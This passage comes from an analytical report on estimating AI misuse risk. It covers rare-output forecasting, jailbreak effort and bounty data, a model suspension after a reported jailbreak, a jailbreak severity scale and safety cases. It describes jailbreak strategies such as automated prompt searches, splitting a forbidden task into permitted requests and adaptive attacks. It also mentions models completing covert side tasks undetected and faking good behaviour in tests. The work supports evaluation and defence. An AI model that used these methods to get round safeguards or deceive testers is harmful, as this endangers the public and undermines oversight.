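which increases with the risk. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n to find the score that only one query in n should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

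In practice, the exponent of the risk shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a query-risk of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Developers could therefore test 1,000 queries, see no harmful outputs, and still predict that the riskiest query in 100,000 would produce one about 10% of the time.

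Small errors in the test can cause large errors in the forecast. If the second measurement were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%. The forecast also assumes a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three known distributions, and Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution. They justify the choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and by how well it fits the data.

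### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The team measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions) were to respond with a particular harmful sentence or its key term. For comparison, the team fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of only the worst ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

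| Quantity | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has a substantial chance of being badly wrong.

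The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead developers to release an unsafe model, while an overestimate may delay a release or waste some testing.

A computer can calculate the probability of one fixed sentence without generating any answers, but this measure misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and checking whether the key term appeared anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. However, they covered at most 10,000 queries, and only topics on which some queries already succeeded fairly often. An answer can also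 contain the key term and still be useless.

The two papers' methods complement each other. Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge counts as harmful. A forecast could use this probability instead of the probability of one fixed sentence, and extreme value theory can extend their estimates beyond the worst query tested.

Forecasts can also help testers decide how to generate queries. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts identified the more productive option 63% of the time, or 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst risk scores become more accurate. This could make a safety assessment more reliable, but a predictable model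 can still fail too often.

### Random prompts instead of random answers

A related problem arises when the model always gives its most probable answer and only the prompts vary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how often a random prompt would make a small model produce one particular token. One method searches for prompts that produce the token and reweights them, while another extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation.

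*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ranked the methods differently. On tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search methods often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of zero. The earlier comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Without that adjustment, extrapolation did better, though it tended to overestimate the rarest events.

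Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, is as likely as nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many points representing the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes new variations of them and repeats. Multiplying together the shares that survive each step gives the estimate. These estimates were less biased than those from the older extrapolation, but they varied more from token to token.

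The new method was usually better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older one was better when underestimates counted much more. A tester checking for catastrophic outputs might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side, because the most dangerous error is an estimate of zero, which looks the same as a perfect result.

### Where the estimates stop being reliable

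Researchers have tested these methods mainly on small or old models. The largest model in the study by Parulekar and Liu had four layers, and Angell and colleagues used open-weight models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Their method also needs access to the weights, so only the developer of a closed commercial model could apply it to that model.

Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the estimator to conversations by multiplying the probability ratios from each turn, but they have not tested this. The products could vary enormously. If each turn's ratio could be ten times too high or too low, a five-turn conversation could count for 100,000 times too much or too little. Testers would also need to simulate users' replies realistically.

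The judge's error rate also limits the estimate, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 cannot reliably measure a risk of one in a million.

Forecasts also become less certain the further they extend beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues tested theirs over at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the same straight line to hold at that scale, but nobody has tested it with that many queries.

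A larger test set does not correct for differences between test prompts and real use. Suppose one kind of prompt has a query-risk of 10% but makes up only one in 100,000 requests during testing. It adds one failure per million requests to the overall rate. If this kind of prompt becomes popular on a forum and its share rises to one in 1,000, it adds 100 failures per million, even though the model has not changed. Developers can reduce this problem by repeating the estimates on recent traffic, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a form of continuous monitoring.

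Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to model. Kazdan and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies, because their formulas treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt. Phi-4's results on the question about xenophobia show how much changing the prompt can matter. On average, an attacker who kept repeating the original wording would need about a million attempts, while one who cycled through the 25 rewrites would need at most about 130, because one rewrite works 19% of the time. An attacker who noticed which rewrites came closest to working could need even fewer.

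A tester can search in the same way, but the worst prompt found gives only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

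## Grading a jailbreak: effort, breadth and severity

An attack success rate measures how often a finished jailbreak works, but not how long it took to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older model and more than seven hours to break the newer one. Judged by success rate alone, the newer model looks only slightly safer, because the institute's jailbreaks worked on 98% of harmful requests to the older model and 89% of those to the newer one.

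The extra work matters because it makes many would-be attackers give up. Anyone curious can spend ten minutes on a jailbreak, but few people have the skill and patience for one that takes an expert a working day. Evaluators therefore also record how much effort a jailbreak takes, how many harmful tasks it works on, and how much its outputs would help an attacker.

### A fortyfold rise in expert time

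By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours, roughly fortyfold, applies to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The expert broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one, so part of the increase may show only that one developer had not fixed a known weakness. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk, because a novice may be unable to use the answer.

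The ratio is also less precise than it looks. Suppose each time came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. Search times would then vary so much by luck that a measured 42-fold rise would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rise in average search time of between 1.1-fold and about 1,600-fold. Real search times probably vary less, because experts learn as they go. The result is good evidence that the newer model was harder to break, but weak evidence that the increase was 40-fold.

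Protection was also very uneven. The table gives the expert time that AISI needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak in three comparisons.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
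| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

A single figure for the time it takes to jailbreak a model would hide how much its defences vary between requests. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of misuse, and developers can defend a subject more easily if it has few harmless uses. Even within one subject, AISI found harmful requests that some models answered without any jailbreak.

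More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on agent security. The science scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, attributes the gains in safety to engineering investment and notes that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

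A safeguard that later fails can still give defenders time. AISI expects the delay to be temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall and less careful developers will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards.

### When software does the searching

AISI's later published results are mostly about cyberattacks, so their times are not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

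The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

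An expert may now spend six hours on a jailbreak while typing very little. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one model until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI's automated technique from February 2026, goes further by generating universal jailbreaks.

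Automation makes human hours an unreliable measure of jailbreak effort. Suppose an expert spends 100 hours building a search program, which then needs one hour of supervision for each of 20 models. The first jailbreak takes 101 hours, each later one takes one hour, and the average is six. All three numbers are correct, but a reader's view of how secure the models are would depend heavily on which one was reported. If the expert publishes the program, the next user can skip the first 100 hours.

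Testers can instead measure effort in computation. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take a single A100 about 80 years. The figure shows how hard OpenAI searched, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak and could find it much sooner, or could use the same method and never find one.

Another option is to cap the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that may call the target model up to 400 times per session. The attacker is told when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. An automatic check then determines whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files inside a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as its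 predecessor, Fable 5.

A fixed budget of calls makes tests easier to repeat, but the result still depends on how well the attacker uses them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful goals, with every apparent success rechecked by a panel of three judge models. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Attacks that used a fixed disguise almost always failed. A budget of 400 calls is therefore a much harder test when the attacker can learn from each call.

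### What bounties and disclosure programmes can show

Developers also learn about jailbreaks from outsiders. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays people who find universal jailbreaks and is meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects them. It also gives people a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Since Fable 5's return in July 2026, Anthropic has run a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model.

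A report of a successful jailbreak is strong evidence because the developer can reproduce the attack and measure how widely it works. If the finder records all their work, including earlier failures, the report also puts an upper limit on the effort needed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000 from Anthropic's week-long challenge in February 2025. The prize for the first universal jailbreak to pass every level was $20,000.

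An absence of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose that testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, with an average of μ hours of work for each one. The chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−T/μ)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, taking μ hours on average to find one, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/μ). Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% lower bound on μ of about T/3. The external bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which would imply an average of at least 330 hours. For Fable 5.1, one outside company, Trajectory Labs, found none in about 74 hours, so the lower bound is only 25 hours.

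These bounds apply to the people who took part and the rules they followed. Hours of work by many beginners are not equivalent to the same number of hours by one specialist, and ten people who try the same idea have searched less than their total hours suggest. Rewards also affect how long people search. A tester who thinks they have a 5% chance of winning $20,000 expects $1,000 on average, which may justify a day or two of work. A criminal who expects to make millions would search for much longer and have little reason to report a success.

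Disclosure programmes also determine who hears about a weakness first. Software companies have long relied on private reports that give them time to issue a fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that the institute examined with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre how far that approach suits AI safeguards. In June 2026, a report about one jailbreak reached the US government and led to the suspension of two commercial models.

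### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to do this. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone.

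The government's concern is known mainly from second-hand accounts. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon told the Trump administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House was worried about China gaining access to the model. Anthropic instead describes a bypass of Fable 5, but both products use the same underlying model, so the two accounts may refer to the same event.

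Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the order contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

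Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models. It says many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

If this comparison is accurate, those outputs gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. But it doesn't show whether the same technique could have unlocked harder tasks that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company's account is the only basis for both that claim and the comparison with other models.

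The same is true of the published verdict from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its support would matter. But a short summary by the company under review is weaker evidence than CAISI's own methods and results would be.

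During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

Anthropic did not say how much the new classifier increased false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. The independent tests in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* used the original safeguards, so their results don't measure this increase.

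The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, the government had also decided to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

In September, Anthropic changed its rules again to let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws and write inputs that demonstrate them, although it still aims to block working exploits. Much of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore no longer require a jailbreak. This shows how much the seriousness of a bypass depends on what the developer chooses to prohibit. It doesn't prove that the June restrictions were unnecessary, since other models had improved in the meantime.

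### How the severity scale works

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its programme for defenders, and published an early version as Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
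|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Outputs at an expert's level, or that greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools can do the same, or only an expert could tell which outputs work |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on only a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes little effort or skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
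| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain is close to uplift, but it measures how much a successful jailbreak helps, not how much the probability of harm changes. It also concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to a professional hacker but too awkward to use for one with little chatbot experience.

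The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the assessor classes the finding as Informational, however easy or well known the technique is.

An assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it, which makes it harder for a company to explain away a high score after calculating it. Assessors might raise the level if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak became much more dangerous when combined with another.

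The level is also meant to guide the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain, since weaker models produced the same results. The scale would then have classed the finding as Informational, even though it led the government to impose export controls. If the technique could also have found flaws that only Mythos can find, the level could have been much higher. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what they needed to test, though the scale alone would not have settled whether the technique could find such flaws.

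### How Log4Shell changes the score

Log4Shell is a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program that records what other software does. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the same output can receive different scores at different times.

In two versions of the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to discover Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could find the flaw at the time, so the capability gain is high. In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is Informational. The capability gain differs because the tools available for comparison have changed, although the model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three cases.

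This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds. An attacker who can find Log4Shell with a free scanner has little reason to jailbreak a chatbot to do so. But the moving baseline has the same accumulation problem as marginal risk, because each model that can find a new class of flaw lowers the score for jailbreaking the next one. Recording the date and the tools used for comparison would at least let later assessors see why a score fell.

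Discoverability can change much faster. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret may go from a score of zero to the full score within a day if someone leaks it. Any published level therefore needs a date, and the developer needs to recheck it when circumstances change.

### Does the sum make sense?

In the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts, the chance of getting past the safeguards, the uplift and the severity multiply one another. Adding scores may therefore look like a mistake, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

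log(N · b · u · v) = log N + log b + log u + log v

Adding the scores is reasonable if one extra point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same factor. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but the scores are ordinal. They rank jailbreaks, so a 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established how much worse.

Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes, while another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on the others. Both add up to 7. If a point on any axis triples the harm, the two are equally serious. But if a point of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten and a point on any other axis only doubles it, the first jailbreak is 125 times as serious as the second. An assessor could use their own judgement to raise the first jailbreak's level, but the result would then rely less on the shared rules.

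The scale also has no separate score for how likely people are to use a jailbreak. Discoverability measures only how easily attackers could obtain the technique. A method that helps criminals extort hospitals may attract thousands of users, while an equally accessible method for attacking an obscure industrial machine may attract almost none. Governments would need an estimate of use as well as a CJS level to judge the expected harm.

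Another weakness is that the scale is a developer's own draft. The rule against lowering a score gives limited protection if the developer also chooses the four original scores, especially since a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. An outside tester could reduce this problem by scoring the same jailbreak separately and publishing the reasons for any disagreement.

Despite these faults, a rough scale may be better than none. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares such a scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which organisations use to rate software flaws. It argues that people need a standard way to discuss the severity of a problem they will never fully solve, a lesson it says the cybersecurity industry took two decades to learn. A jailbreak is harder to score than most software flaws, though, because it may work only some of the time and may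 stop working when the developer updates a classifier.

Adoption has been slow. In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the framework an early draft on its page, and there was little sign of other developers publishing scores. Anthropic used the four axes in its September system card for Fable 5.1. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, but gave no CJS levels for the individual weaknesses that testers had found. The statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the High level or below.

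The tests by Trajectory Labs show why individual scores would be useful. The company sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In one, Fable 5.1 had only found and patched a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that were each permitted. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker model. The techniques needed substantial manual work and were specific to each task, so they would probably score low for breadth and ease of weaponisation. Their score for capability gain is less certain. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, but does not present this as a test result.

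## Stating the residual harm

A severity score ranks one jailbreak against others, but a company or regulator deciding on a release also needs to know how much harm is likely to follow. Residual harm is the marginal harm that an assessor still expects once all the safeguards are in place. For one kind of harm over one year,

residual harm = expected harm with the model and its safeguards − expected harm without the model

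Residual harm can be measured in harmful events, deaths or money. A rate of harmful outputs, however, is the share of answers that are harmful, and an attack success rate is the share of test attacks that succeed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses across all tested systems rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. This rise shows that jailbreaks work, but it doesn't measure how many people will use them or what they could do with the answers.

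*LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of guardrails for business agents, defines "residual risk" as the share of risky runs in which a forbidden final action still goes through. This is a miss rate, which differs from residual harm because it doesn't depend on how often criminals attack the system.

Observed incidents are real harms, but a count of them includes harms that would have happened without the model and leaves out those that nobody noticed or traced to it.

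### One added event a year

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harm, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. Leaving severity out of the general formula for now, the model adds

1,000 × 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 1

harmful event a year. Without safeguards it would add 20.

Another ten events a year would happen anyway, because 1% of the 1,000 people succeed with other tools. The public record would contain about 11 events a year instead of ten, and chance alone would move the count by about three in a typical year. Even someone who knew the baseline exactly would need about 40 years of records for the excess to reach two standard deviations.

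The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Original value | Range | Added events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt the harm | 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.2 to 4 |
| Chance of success with the model | 3% | 1.5% to 10% | 0.25 to 4.5 |
| Chance of success without it | 1% | 2.5% down to 0.3% | 0.25 to 1.35 |

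Doubling the number of attempts doubles the added harm. Errors in the success rates can matter more, because uplift is the difference between the rates with and without the model. If the chance of success is 1% without the model, then the added harm is half as large when the chance with the model is 2% instead of 3%.

Uplift is also hard to measure. With a 1% baseline, this calculation would give anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 events a year across the 95% interval from the laboratory trial of novices described earlier.

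The share of people who get past the safeguards can change fastest. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, that share could rise from 5% to nearly 100% within days, and the model would then add about 20 events a year. The most important uncertainty is therefore probably uplift on the day of the assessment and the strength of the safeguards afterwards.

Varying one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The model adds 58 events a year if every input is at its worst value, and prevents a small fraction of one event a year if every input is at its best. All four inputs are unlikely to be at an extreme together, so assessors often use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its range thousands of times and records the spread of results.

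*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For AI capabilities at the time, the highest of its three estimates of total risk was about 200 times the lowest. Assuming much more capable AI only roughly doubled the middle estimate, so the uncertainty was far larger than the effect of better AI. The inputs were guesses by language models imitating experts, and drawing 100,000 samples describes the spread of those guesses precisely without making them better informed.

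### When one event outweighs the rest

Average harm per event can be misleading, even when its inputs are correct, if a rare event is far more severe than the rest. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful events cost $100,000 each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $10.1 million per event, and 99% of it comes from the one catastrophe.

With one added event a year, an observer who kept records for 20 years would have a 98% chance of seeing only small events. The observer would then estimate the average cost at $100,000, about a hundred times too low. The true average of $10.1 million also describes any single year poorly, since no event costs close to that amount. Severe scenarios should be reported separately, and here the catastrophe has a chance of about one in 1,000 per year.

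### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk in a given deployment is below a stated level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, borrows the idea from a British defence standard. A developer can argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, but once the model can, the argument has to rest on safeguards.

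*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument from safeguards for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm as more than two weeks of work.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer. The main result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

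The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The software notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks.

The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from one success, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

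R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with no assistant, then with the guarded one, and subtracts the first from the second. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for all r requests. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later.

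Suppose an unguarded assistant gives a novice a 3% chance of success after 100 days and 200 requests, and no chance before that. If safeguards add half a day of jailbreaking to each request, the novice needs 200 days. Of 1,000 people who try each year, perhaps 400 would persist for 100 days but only 20 for 200 days, so expected successes fall from 12 a year to 0.6. If five people would persist for the 300 days needed without any assistant, 0.15 successes a year would happen anyway, and the residual harm is 0.45 events a year. Anyone patient enough can still get past the safeguards in this example, but they reduce harm because most people give up first.

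### A month to respond

A risk estimate made before release goes out of date as more people look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, monitors social media and black markets, and can buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford. The developer feeds each new result into the risk model. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

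The team chose a month as an example and tested it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example inputs, novices still needed a long time to use what they learned, so annual risk took about three months to cross the threshold, which leaves enough time to respond.

The same plan would fail for sexual deepfakes, because each request can harm someone and there could be thousands of victims within the month. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method does not suit harms that happen this quickly, and they do not solve the problem.

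### Where the safety case is weakest

The red-team hours are the best-measured part of the argument, but paid testers cannot show how long a real attacker would persist. Experts estimate that time, as well as the number of attempts and the damage from a success. In the example above, if 100 people instead of 20 would persist for 200 days, residual harm rises from 0.45 to 2.85 events a year.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risk model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that each attempt is independent. A shared jailbreak would help many people at once, which could make the worst years much worse than one would expect from the average. Combining many cautious assumptions can also make an evaluation raise repeated false alarms, which burden developers and may lose their trust.

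The case also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. One of the team's arguments in 2025 was that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument now needs new evidence, because in September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. The team's other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, does not depend on how capable the model is.

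Finally, the safeguards have to stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's commitments and the view that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can leave a gap by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added harm may have been slight, but the gap lasted eleven months, far longer than the month allowed in the example.

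### Principles without a number

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general process in five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which threat actors they are considering, then describe the safeguards. They gather evidence, with outside parties collecting or checking it. They then plan regular reassessments and explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

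The description of safeguards covers limits on what the system will do and who can use it, as well as the maintenance that keeps those limits effective. Maintenance is easy to overlook, but the contractor chats show why it should be included.

These steps apply to many kinds of misuse and don't require a numerical estimate of harm, but they don't settle how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to decide this, by linking safeguard measurements to release thresholds. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, still finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends judging each major deployment of a model separately, since safeguards may differ across platforms and access tiers.

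### What a 2026 system card claims

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model at CB-1, the level for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but below CB-2, the level for help with novel ones. It reports cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also temporarily widened the safety margin.

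CB-1 is a judgement about capability, and the statement about jailbreaks concerns robustness. Neither is an estimate of how many people will try to cause harm or how many will succeed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), a separate document that covers the whole company, considers capabilities and safeguards together. It rates the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. A reader cannot tell from these words whether the company means one chance in 1,000 a year or one in a million.

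The baselines differ too. Anthropic defines marginal risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, whereas Clymer and colleagues compare deploying an assistant with not deploying it. Anthropic also assesses what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices, which helps with the accumulation problem described earlier.

### Misuse that someone noticed

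Evidence from real use can correct the estimates in a risk model, but it is incomplete. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Only one misuse case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That may reflect better safeguards, but Fable 5 was generally available for only about two months of that period, and the company could report only what it detected.

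Counts of banned accounts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The number can rise because misuse has increased, because detection has improved or because the company has tightened its rules. A ban also doesn't show whether the user could have caused any harm, and one person may lose several accounts.

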